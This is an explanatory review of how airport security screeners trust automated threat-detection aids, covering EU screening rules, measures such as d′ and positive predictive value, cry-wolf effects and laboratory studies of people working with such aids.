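# Trust in automated decision aids among airport security screeners and other security operators

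## The screening task, the aids and how trust is measured

Airport security screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide which bags need a further search. Many now work with a decision aid, software that advises them whether, and often where, a threat may be present. Where screeners make the final decision, an alarm's effect depends on how they respond to it. They may dismiss correct alarms if they trust the aid too little, or follow its mistakes if they trust it too much. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is for the task at hand.

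Radiologists and metro security staff face much the same problem, but most studies of working security operators concern cabin baggage at airports. Much of that research comes from a connected group of researchers at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland and at CASRA, the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications in Zurich, which also makes software for airports. Their studies share definitions and equipment, so the results are easy to compare, but agreement among them is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams.

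### One bag at a checkpoint

The screening machine sends X-rays through a bag, and dense material weakens the beam more than light material does. Modern machines measure this weakening at more than one energy, so they can estimate both the density and the effective atomic number of the contents (Akcay and Breckon, 2020, *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*). A look-up table converts these two values into artificial colours. The screener sees a coloured image in which the contents overlap and many everyday objects look unfamiliar.

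Some screeners sit beside the machine and others work in a remote room; CASRA (2024) studied a European airport that uses both arrangements. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, report that many airports allow 15 seconds for each image. They built the same limit into their simulator, where the screener clicks either "OK" or "NOT OK". At a real checkpoint, "OK" releases the bag and "NOT OK" sends it to secondary search, where another screener opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), a screener who cannot tell whether a bag holds a prohibited article must reject it or have it screened again.

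Nobody opens a bag that the screener has cleared, so a wrong "OK" usually goes unnoticed and the screener learns nothing from it. This makes it hard for screeners to adjust their trust in an aid, because they rarely find out whether they or the aid was right.

The search would be hard even with perfect feedback. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) list several reasons in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, starting with the rarity of threats. Real bombs and guns almost never turn up, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. The set of possible threats is also open-ended, so no screener can memorise everything worth stopping. A bag may hold more than one prohibited item, so screeners have to keep searching after they find one. Visibility also varies a great deal from image to image. CASRA says that unusual viewpoints, overlapping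 objects and visually complex bags make recognition harder.

Training helps with some of this, although it can't make threats less rare. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that European rules require at least six hours of image-recognition training and testing every six months. To limit fatigue, the same rules require a break of at least ten minutes after no more than 20 minutes of continuous image inspection.

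### What the aids detect and what they show

The older kind of aid, the explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB), responds to material and marks areas of the image that could contain explosive, usually with a coloured frame. The European Commission requires such equipment to detect specified quantities of explosive whatever their shape, position or orientation. The equipment must also raise an alarm when an item prevents detection from working, so an alarm can mean either that the machine has found suspicious material or that it could not examine part of the bag properly.

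Automated prohibited item detection systems (APIDS) detect items by their shape. They use deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and their makers train them on hundreds or thousands of images for each type of item. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) surveyed ten companies that offer them. Essentially all the products detect guns, knives and other sharp objects, and most draw a coloured box around the detected item within a few seconds. The makers that disclosed figures reported detection rates above 80%, often above 90%, and false-alarm rates that averaged below 5%. Each maker used its own set of items, so the products cannot be ranked by these figures.

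What the display shows about each detection matters more for the study of trust than these rates. Most APIDS compute a confidence score for each detection, but few makers show it by default. Most also leave out the category of the suspected item unless the airport turns it on. With these defaults, the screener sees the same box around a near-certain gun and a doubtful one, and has only the image to tell them apart.

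Computed tomography (CT) produces a 3D image of a bag that the screener can rotate, whereas older machines show the bag from one or two viewpoints. CT itself gives no advice, but both kinds of aid run on CT machines, and both also exist for flat images. CT makes it easier for the screener to check an alarm because the marked object can be viewed from another side.

The two kinds of aid are at very different stages of adoption. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) tests security equipment for its member states and lists what meets its standards. Its EDSCB list, updated in July (ECAC, 2026), is 32 pages long and has entries going back to 2017. Its APIDS list, issued the same month (ECAC, 2026), has two entries, software from SeeTrue and from Smiths Detection, first listed in January and April 2026. Both run on CT machines and meet Standard 1, one of three standards in the EU regulation.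 ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* leaves approval and certification to the authority in each state, although the trade press tends to call a listing "certification" too. Screeners have therefore had years to form habits around explosives alarms, but much less time to do so around alarms for guns and knives.

### Who decides what an alarm means

Airports handle an alarm in one of two ways. Under on-screen alarm resolution, the screener looks at the marked area and may dismiss the alarm if it seems false. Under an automated decision, every alarmed bag goes to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) explain that some countries keep on-screen resolution because false alarms would otherwise slow the checkpoint. A comparison of the two procedures should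 therefore consider searches and queues as well as detection.

European law now treats the two aids differently. The European Commission requires a second screening method for every EDSCB alarm, which amounts to an automated decision. It makes an exception for equipment that was installed before 1 July 2023 and is used without APIDS. Screeners using this equipment may resolve the alarm by examining the image, and must send the bag for further screening only if the identity of an article remains unclear. APIDS alarms need only be resolved "to the satisfaction of the screener". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other chapters of the aviation security rules but did not change these provisions on cabin baggage.

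The 2023 regulation also requires airports using EDSCB to have either a screener view each image or APIDS analyse it, even when nothing alarms. An airport with both aids can therefore release some bags that no person has looked at. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports that the newly listed Smiths product is meant for such "alarm-only" workflows.

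These arrangements determine which decisions a screener's trust can affect. With on-screen resolution, the screener can overrule the aid by dismissing an alarm or by stopping a bag that has none. An automated decision leaves the screener able only to stop bags without alarms, while an alarm-only workflow leaves the screener able only to dismiss alarms. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), a laboratory study of metro screening, uses "automated decision" for a mode that hides the images the software considers safe and leaves the operator to recheck the rest. That is close to an alarm-only workflow and nearly the opposite of what airport researchers mean by the term.

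### Putting threats into the queue

Threat image projection, or TIP, lets an airport measure how well screeners detect threats without waiting years for enough real ones. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item into the live image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, the bag goes to secondary search.

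Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, put the usual TIP rate at 1–4% of bags; at the European airport they studied, it was 2.9%. In a covert test, an instructed person carries a real or simulated prohibited item through the checkpoint, and the quality-control team records whether the staff find it. According to Huegli and colleagues (2022), TIP and covert tests together raise the prevalence of threats that screeners experience to about 2–4%. Screeners who never find anything stop expecting to, so these methods are used to keep them looking as well as to measure their performance.

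TIP covers only the inspection of images, while covert tests can also cover the search by hand and the pat-down. Covert tests produce much less data, however. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,184 of them, compared with nearly 1.2 million TIP events from 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who did well on TIP also tended to do well on covert tests, which supports using TIP to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones. It is less useful for estimating how many real threats they would catch. The hit rate was higher on TIP than on covert tests, and in earlier work that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the TIP images at one airport looked unrealistic.

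The TIP records in that four-year data set can't be used to study trust in automated explosives detection, because the machines didn't have it. The records show how well screeners search without such an aid. They also lack a usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for breaches such as oversized liquids, and the system counts those rejections together with mistaken ones.

### Measuring the aid

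An aid can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and the usual measures all come from counting these four results. Suppose 1,000 bags pass through a machine and 40 hold a test explosive. The aid alarms on 80% of those 40 and on 10% of the harmless bags. These rates are invented, but they lie within the ranges Huegli and colleagues gave in 2022 for multi-view EDSCB, which were 75–90% for bags with explosives and 6–20% for harmless bags.

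| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat in the bag | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| No threat in the bag | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of bags that contain a threat or test item, here 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The hit rate is the share of threats that the aid flags, 32 out of 40. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that it flags, 96 out of 960. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a flagged bag contains a threat, 32 out of 128, or 25%. Three in four alarms are false because harmless bags greatly outnumber those containing threats.

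Accuracy, the share of bags on which the aid is right, is a misleading summary of its performance. The aid here is right on 89.6% of bags, but an aid that never alarmed would be right on 96% of the same bags while missing every threat.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", avoids this problem. It expresses how well a person or machine separates threats from harmless bags, apart from any leaning towards yes or no:

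d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations. For the aid in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.12. A d′ of zero means the aid flags threats at the same rate as harmless bags.

Suppose the manufacturer makes the same aid readier to alarm, so that it flags 90% of threats and 20% of harmless bags. Its d′ is still 2.12, but its PPV falls from 25% to 16% because it now gives 192 false alarms along with 36 true ones. The aid separates threats from harmless bags as well as before, but the screener has more reason to doubt each alarm. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, concluded from a simulator experiment that d′ and PPV together describe an aid better than accuracy alone.

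PPV also depends on prevalence, which researchers set in their experiments. Huegli and colleagues put a prohibited item in 12.5% of the images in their 2022 study and an explosive in 4.2%. The overall figure was 24% in their 2025 experiment and 50% in the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues. An alarm may therefore be much less likely to be correct at an airport than in one of these simulators, even if the software is the same.

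### Measuring the operator

Two behavioural measures record how far people go along with an aid. Compliance concerns the images with an alarm, and reliance those without:

Compliance = alarmed images on which the operator reports a threat ÷ all alarmed images

Reliance = unalarmed images on which the operator reports no threat ÷ all unalarmed images

If a screener reports a threat on 40 of the 128 alarmed images in the table, compliance is 31%. That figure alone doesn't show how well the screener distinguished true alarms from false ones. If the 40 were 24 true alarms and 16 false ones, the screener followed 75% of the true alarms and only 17% of the false. If they were 10 true alarms and 30 false ones, the screener followed 31% of each and could have done as well by picking alarms at random. Only separate counts for true and false alarms can distinguish these cases. Separate counts also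 reveal a cry-wolf effect, in which operators ignore true alarms after experiencing many false ones.

Reliance is an even less informative measure. If the same screener clears 850 of the 872 unalarmed images, reliance is 97%, but nearly all of those 850 images show harmless bags that anyone ought to clear. They may still include six of the eight threats that the aid missed. Each of those six is an omission error, in which the operator misses a threat that the aid also failed to mark, but together they barely change the reliance rate.

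Neither measure proves that the aid influenced anyone, because a screener who ignored the frames would still agree with them on many easy bags. To find out what the advice changed, researchers need comparable people who work without it, so the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues included a group of screeners with no aid. Miscues, which are alarms on a harmless part of the image when the real threat is elsewhere in it, also complicate measurement. A screener who disbelieves the frame, keeps searching and finds the knife will answer "NOT OK", which the formula counts as compliance even though the screener overruled the aid about where to look.

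Reported trust is how trustworthy operators say the aid is on a questionnaire. The airport studies mostly use the *Checklist of Trust between People and Automation*, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 items, such as "The system is reliable", on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "totally agree". Chavaillaz and colleagues distinguish between how trustworthy a person thinks the system is, how willing they are to depend on it, and what they then do. The checklist measures the first of these, while compliance and reliance are measures of the third.

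The instruments also differ in how finely they measure trust. In the 2022 experiment, each screener who worked with the aid judged 384 images and was asked to fill in the checklist once, afterwards. A single score cannot show whether someone believed the aid on one bag and doubted it on the next, as a well-calibrated operator would if the aid were sometimes wrong. A high score, like a high rate of compliance, may come from a screener with good judgement or from one who has stopped using their own judgement. The evidence has to establish when operators follow an aid that is right and overrule one that is wrong, not just whether they trust it.

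## What theory predicts when threats are rare

Early research on trust in automation concentrated on fields such as aviation, the military and manufacturing (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*). Two features of baggage screening affect how theories of trust in automation apply to it. Bags almost never contain the threats the aid looks for, and the screener sees the same image as the aid and can judge it without help.

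### Trust, self-confidence and use

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine influence trust in it, trust influences the intention to use it, and that intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and self-confidence can all affect whether it does. A screener's answers on a trust questionnaire should therefore be only loosely related to how the screener responds to alarms.

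Lee and See expect misuse when operators trust a machine more than its abilities warrant, and disuse when they trust it less. Both terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who define misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as neglect of it. A screener misuses the aid by clearing a bag merely because it has no frame, and disuses it by dismissing every frame without looking. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often arise because the trade-off between false alarms and misses was set without considering how rare the condition is. On this view, whoever set the machine's threshold bears much of the blame for ignored alarms.

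Lee and See say that trust should be specific as well as calibrated, meaning that it should vary with the function in use and the current conditions. A screener with unspecific trust has one opinion of the whole machine, while a screener with more specific trust might have a high opinion of its gun alarms, a low opinion of its explosives alarms, and a separate opinion of what it means when no frame appears.

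Trust can rest on a machine's past performance, on an understanding of how it works, or on knowledge of what its designers built it for. Screeners see little of its performance, so their trust has to depend more on understanding. A screener who knows that an explosive detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) must also raise an alarm when it cannot examine part of a bag can treat such an alarm as a reason to check that part, while a colleague who doesn't know this might count it as another mistake.

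People also compare the aid with themselves. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) report in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than their own ability. Two screeners with the same opinion of an aid may therefore use it differently, and the one more confident in their own ability should overrule it more often. This helps only if the confidence is justified, and a screener who seldom learns of a wrong "OK" has little evidence for it. Madhavan, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, describes earlier work in which people lost trust in an aid that missed targets they had easily spotted, even when the aid was more accurate than they were overall.

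*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the three layers of trust that Hoff and Bashir (2015) distinguish. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on present circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. This suggests that screeners' trust in explosives alarms, which many have seen for years, should depend mostly on experience, while their trust in the much newer APIDS should depend more on temperament and the situation at the checkpoint.

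However, temperament is a poor predictor of misuse. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, and they call for further study.

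All these accounts treat trust largely as one attitude that can be higher or lower. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, instead separates two responses to a warning system, compliance with its alarms and reliance on its silence. If the two are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. If a single attitude governs both, a long run of false alarms should also reduce reliance. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that some earlier experiments support Meyer's separation, but that in others false alarms weakened both responses.

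### Ten thousand bags

Suppose 10,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 100 of them contain a test explosive. Aid A has a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, both within the ranges given earlier for multi-view EDSCB. Aid B has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 86 | 80 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 495 |
| PPV | 4.2% | 13.9% |
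| Explosives without an alarm | 14 | 20 |
| Harmless bags without an alarm | 7,920 | 9,405 |
| Share of unalarmed bags that are harmless | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Both aids distinguish threats from non-threats reasonably well, with a d′ of 1.92 for Aid A and 2.49 for Aid B. But when threats are rare, about 24 in 25 of A's alarms and six in seven of B's are false. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem with collision warnings for drivers.

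Aid A marks six more explosives than Aid B, but screeners would have to act on 93% of A's true alarms to find as many explosives as they would by acting on all of B's. Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person with an aid may outperform a person alone only if the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low (cited in Wickens and Colcombe, 2007, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*).

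Real bombs are far rarer than test items. At a purely hypothetical rate of one bomb in ten million bags, Aid A would give two million false alarms over those ten million bags and have an 86% chance of marking the bomb, so about one alarm in 2.3 million would be true. For Aid B, one alarm in 625,000 would be true. A screener who viewed 200,000 bags a year would see a bomb once every 50 years on average. With Aid A, the same screener would see about 40,000 false alarms a year, and virtually every alarm outside tests would be false.

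### When a search is worth its cost

A low PPV does not by itself make an alarm worth ignoring. That depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose the screener knows only that the aid has raised an alarm. Clearing the bag is a mistake if it holds a threat, which happens with a probability equal to the PPV. Searching it is a mistake if it is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − PPV. The expected costs are therefore:

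Expected cost of clearing = PPV × cost of a miss

Expected cost of searching = (1 − PPV) × cost of a needless search

The screener should search when clearing has the higher expected cost:

PPV × cost of a miss > (1 − PPV) × cost of a needless search

Searching after an alarm is worthwhile if a miss is more than (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV times as bad as a needless search. This ratio is the number of false alarms for each true one. It is 1,980 ÷ 86, or about 23, for Aid A and about six for Aid B. These thresholds assume that a search always finds the threat. If searches found only four in five threats, the thresholds would rise by a quarter, to about 29 and eight.

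At one bomb in ten million bags, the thresholds are about 2.3 million searches for Aid A and 625,000 for Aid B. If a needless search costs €5 in staff time and delay, an invented but not absurd figure, a missed bomb would have to cost more than about €12 million to justify searching all of A's alarms, or about €3 million for B's. The loss of a full airliner would cost far more than either. If bombs were a thousand times rarer, A's threshold would be about €12 billion, and it would be much less clear whether searching every alarm was justified. Nobody knows the true prevalence well enough to settle the question by calculation, and prevalence may itself depend on how many bags airports search.

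The same rule applies differently to the screener, who deals day to day with a queue, a colleague who has to open the bags, and an occasional test. Dismissing an alarm can be a sensible response to those pressures but a bad policy for the airport.

### What the screener's own look adds

The analysis so far assumes that screeners act on the alarm alone, but they also see the image. If the image helps them at all to tell true alarms from false ones, the probability of a threat differs from one alarm to the next, and a single PPV no longer describes every alarm.

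Suppose a screener finds 70% of bags with explosives and 10% of harmless bags suspicious, whether or not the aid has raised an alarm. These rates are invented. Of Aid A's 2,066 alarms, 258 will then be for bags that look suspicious, and 60 of those alarms will be true, a PPV of 23%. The other 1,808 will be for bags that look harmless, and 26 of those will be true, a PPV of 1.4%. The cost rule applies to each group separately. Searching a suspicious-looking bag is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about three searches. For a harmless-looking bag, the threshold is just under 70 searches.

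The screener can combine the image and the aid in several ways:

| Bags sent to search | Explosives found | Needless searches |
|---|---|---|
| Every suspicious-looking bag, whatever the aid does | 70 | 990 |
| Only alarmed bags that also look suspicious | 60 | 198 |
| Every alarmed bag and no others | 86 | 1,980 |
| Every alarmed bag, plus unalarmed bags that look suspicious | 96 | 2,772 |

Dismissing alarms can therefore be rational. If a miss is as bad as 50 needless searches, a screener who cannot see the image should send all of A's alarms to search, because 50 is more than 23, but one who can see it should dismiss the alarms that look harmless. Doing so avoids 1,782 needless searches, while the 26 missed explosives count as only 1,300. If a miss is as bad as 100 needless searches, the same dismissals are a mistake.

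The first row of the table shows that screeners who always prefer their own opinion stop the same bags as they would without the aid. An alarm helps only if it makes the screener search some bags that look just slightly doubtful, or look again and see something new.

These results depend on how well the screener can tell true alarms from false ones by looking. A screener who found both equally suspicious would gain nothing from looking and should treat all alarms alike. The last row also assumes that the aid and the screener make their mistakes independently. If the explosives that the aid misses are also hard for people to see, the screener will add fewer than ten finds.

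### How false alarms lead people to ignore true ones

The arithmetic gives the best response for an operator given the costs, but people may not follow it. Manzey and colleagues tested this with students who ran a simulated chemical plant and responded to alarms about the quality of its product. The alarm system always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied only how often the product was faulty, which moved the PPV from 10% to 90%. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so under the cost rule students should treat an alarm as correct only when the PPV is above 50%.

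In the first experiment, the 56 participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 who worked with a system whose alarms were true at most half the time (a PPV of 50% or less), 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Ignoring so many is an extreme cry-wolf effect, but it was also a good way to earn points and left more time for the other task. Manzey and colleagues accept that ignoring alarms can be rational in such conditions, "albeit not with respect to safety".

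Another 16 of the 35 responded to some alarms and ignored others. This resembles probability matching, in which people follow roughly the share of alarms that they expect to be true. Matching is a poor strategy for people who cannot tell the alarms apart, even though it feels like a fair compromise. At a PPV of 30%, someone who follows a random 30% of alarms is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignores them all. A screener who followed a random 4% of Aid A's alarms would catch only three or four of the 86 explosives it marked.

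The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, where 80 new participants could check each alarm against other data in about eight seconds, and the check was always accurate. Even when only 10% of alarms were correct (a PPV of 10%), participants checked most alarms, and they made the correct decision on 98% of them. They accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm much more readily than a 10% risk of a miss, although both errors lost them the same number of points. A third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, and only three of its 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth experiment, the added workload of another task did affect the result.

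A secondary search is the closest a screener can get to that perfect check. Looking at the marked area is quicker but may give the wrong answer, so a screener can examine every alarm carefully and still dismiss true ones. A screener who has stopped examining alarms will also dismiss true ones, but only this behavior fits the usual description of the cry-wolf effect. Measuring how long screeners look, and counting compliance separately for true and false alarms, would help distinguish the two cases.

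Feedback at the checkpoint tends to lower trust in alarms. When a screener sends a bag that triggered an alarm to be searched, it nearly always turns out to be harmless, and the screener's estimate of the PPV (the share of alarms that are correct) falls. Outside of tests, a screener who wrongly dismisses a true alarm doesn't learn of the mistake, so the estimate isn't corrected upwards.

### Why silence is persuasive

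An omission error can happen in two ways. The operator may search the image less thoroughly because the aid has marked nothing, or may search it just as thoroughly but require stronger evidence before stopping the bag.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain the loss of attention. Complacency, which means checking the automation too little, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of searching carefully oneself. A screener inspecting images has only one main task, so the conditions do not quite match those that Parasuraman and Manzey describe for complacency. But screeners are short of time, and they can save a few seconds by searching less carefully when an image has no frame.

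Demanding stronger evidence can be reasonable. With Aid A, the probability that a bag holds a test explosive is 1% before the aid gives its result and 0.18% if it raises no alarm. A slightly odd shape that would justify a search at 1% may not justify one at 0.18%. A screener who reasons this way will stop fewer unalarmed bags, both harmless and dangerous, but will still distinguish between them as well as before. The hit rate and false-alarm rate therefore both fall, while d′ stays the same. If the screener has stopped looking properly, d′ falls. Comparing screeners who have the aid with people who don't can show which has happened.

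The table of 10,000 bags shows how the same aid can encourage both too little trust and too much. Aid A is wrong about 96% of the time when it raises an alarm and right 99.8% of the time when it doesn't. A screener who learned only from these frequencies would come to distrust the alarms and trust their absence, which a single trust score could not express. Visser and colleagues argue that trust and distrust are separate dimensions that can coexist, and Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance allows for the same pattern in behaviour.

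The 99.8% makes Aid A look better than it is because, like overall accuracy, it mostly reflects how rare explosives are. For safety, the more important figure is the 14% of explosives that Aid A leaves unmarked, which screeners have almost no way of noticing. People respond to misses, but only when they can find out about them. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, every participant relied on the system's silence when it was right at least 86% of the time, however many false alarms they had seen. In the second experiment, participants could also check the system's silence, and they did so more as soon as its accuracy fell from 98% to 93%.

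Distrusting the aid's alarms and trusting its silence do the most damage in combination. A screener who searches only bags that both trigger an alarm and look suspicious finds 60 of the 100 explosives, ten fewer than the same screener would find with no aid. But needless searches fall from 990 to 198, so the checkpoint may seem to be running better. Replacing Aid A with Aid B would remove three quarters of the false alarms and should make the remaining alarms easier to believe. But it would not discourage screeners from trusting silence, which would still be right 99.8% of the time even though Aid B would miss six more explosives than Aid A.

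## Laboratory experiments with people who are not screeners

A laboratory is the easiest place to compare people who have an aid with people who do the same work without one. Most participants are students or other members of the public who have never worked at a checkpoint. The researchers plan the aid's mistakes in advance, so they know how accurate it is. If they also test people without the aid, they can calculate how well a person and the aid should perform together, which is a stricter standard than whether the aid helped.

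### What a person and an aid could achieve together

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance against seven models of a joint decision by a person and an aid. The most efficient model, optimal weighting, treats the person and the aid as two detectors that examine the same image separately. Each rates how strongly the image suggests a threat. These ratings vary from image to image but are higher on average for threats than for harmless bags, and d′ is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

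The joint decision rests on a weighted sum of the two numbers. If the person's number has weight a and the aid's has weight b, the gap between threats and harmless bags becomes a × d′ person + b × d′ aid, and the standard deviation of the sum is √(a² + b²). Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the joint d′. It is largest when each weight is proportional to that detector's own d′, and it then equals:

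joint d′ = √(d′ person² + d′ aid²)

A person with a d′ of 1.5 is right on 77% of images, and an aid with a d′ of 2.95 is right on 93%, if neither leans towards yes or no. Together they could reach a d′ of √(2.25 + 8.70), or 3.31, and be right on 95%.

That figure is a ceiling, and it holds only under demanding assumptions. The numbers must follow normal curves with the same spread for threats and harmless bags. The two detectors must make their mistakes independently. The person has to know how good each detector is in order to weight them properly. The aid also has to pass on its actual number, whereas most airport displays show a box or nothing. For a yes-or-no aid, a technical supplement called *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives an approximate ceiling:

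joint d′ = √(d′ person² + d′ aid² − 0.3 × d′ person × d′ aid)

In the example this comes to 3.10. To reach it, the person would have to accept weaker evidence of a threat after an alarm and require stronger evidence without an alarm, adjusting by exactly the right amount in each case.

Several of Bartlett and McCarley's other models describe cruder habits. Their formulas give these results for the same person and aid:

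| How the person combines the two answers | Joint d′ |
|---|---|
| Weights the aid's graded evidence by ability | 3.31 |
| Weights the aid's graded evidence equally with their own | 3.15 |
| Makes the best possible use of a yes-or-no aid | 3.10 |
| Always follows the better of the two, here the aid | 2.95 |
| Follows the aid 93% of the time, matching its accuracy | 2.80 |
| Reports a threat if either of them detects one | 2.73 |
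| Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | 2.09 |
| Ignores the aid | 1.50 |

When the person and the aid disagree about a bag that contains a knife, the aid is right about four times out of five, so tossing a coin to settle disagreements finds fewer knives than copying the aid. Of 100 bags that contain a knife, both will detect about 72, the aid alone 21 and the person alone five, and both will miss two. Someone who copies the aid finds 93 knives, and someone who tosses a coin over the 26 disagreements finds about 85.

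### What people achieve in practice

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022) applied these models to baggage screening. Participants judged whether coloured X-ray images contained a knife, both alone and with a written yes-or-no diagnosis from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Over three experiments, the researchers varied when the diagnosis appeared relative to the image, how certain the target was and how often a bag held a knife. These changes hardly affected performance, which came closest to the coin-toss model, the least efficient they considered, in which the person defers to the aid with a probability of 50%.

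For the person and aid in the table, this would mean that the aid raised d′ from 1.50 to 2.09, but that the person would have done far better by copying it. A similar result could arise without anyone choosing at random, however. If half the participants had always copied the aid and half had always ignored it, their average d′ would have been about 2.2, which is hard to distinguish from 2.09. Bartlett and McCarley make a similar point about an older theory, in which operators change how much evidence they require after each alarm. Almost any tendency to agree with an aid produces that pattern, so observing it does not establish how people decide.

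People also use aids inefficiently in tasks that don't involve luggage. Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether a square of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, when the split was only 52 to 48. With a 93%-accurate aid, participants performed closest to the two least efficient models. Boskemper and colleagues nevertheless found that people used the aid far less efficiently with bags than in this abstract task, possibly because people who search a bag and find no knife feel they have checked the aid's answer, while people looking at coloured dots do not.

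The same shortfall occurs in face matching, in which an operator decides whether two photographs show the same person. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments in which people assisted by facial recognition software consistently did worse than the software alone. A later experiment, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, added a measure of trust. Participants who said they trusted the software gained more from it than those who did not, but on average they still did worse than the software alone. They also seemed more likely to accept its errors. Even undiscriminating trust can therefore improve accuracy when an aid is much more accurate than its user, so a rise in accuracy does not prove that trust has become better calibrated.

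In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not, yet people came closest to ideal performance with the less accurate aids. An unbiased aid that is right 60% of the time has a d′ of only 0.51. Combining it perfectly with a person whose d′ is 1.5 would raise the total to 1.58, so ignoring it barely affects performance. An operator who half-ignores every aid, whatever its accuracy, will therefore appear well calibrated only when the aid is poor.

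### Giving the operator more than a yes or no

Laboratory evidence suggests that makers of automated prohibited item detection systems (APIDS) may not recover much of the lost performance by displaying confidence scores instead of only a yes or no. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did about as well with a bare answer as with one that came with an estimate of its strength. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) presented the aid's output as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions and verbal descriptions with a spatial element. The aid improved performance in every format, but people remained highly inefficient at using it.

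Zhou asked whether the best format depends on how accurate the aid is. Graduate students searched images for knives, guns, scissors and cutters. They had nine seconds per image, and 30% of the images contained a prohibited item. The binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". The likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The third format hid the images that the software classified as safe. Every student used all three formats, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was.

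With the binary alarm, students did better as the aid improved. With the likelihood alarm, they did worst at the highest accuracy, where their average d′ of 1.87 was well below the aid's own 2.56. Zhou suggests that when an aid is nearly always right, extra gradations just cause confusion. This can't fully explain the result, because at 90% accuracy the two uncertain messages appeared on only about 16 images in 100. A student who followed the clear messages and guessed on those 16 would still have had a d′ of about 2.4. Either the students also overruled many clear messages, or the result is partly due to chance in a very small sample.

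Only 18 datasets were usable, six at each level of accuracy. Zhou had recruited 21 students and removed one because his accuracy fell below the aid's, reasoning that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But Boskemper and colleagues found that people tend to perform worse than the aid, so removing such participants makes the joint results look better. Zhou also reports that, at the lowest accuracy, performance with the binary alarm was about 70% above the aid's own. This mostly reflects the weakness of the aid. It implies a joint d′ of about 1.8, and Zhou puts most participants' unaided d′ at roughly 2, so the weak aid may not have helped them.

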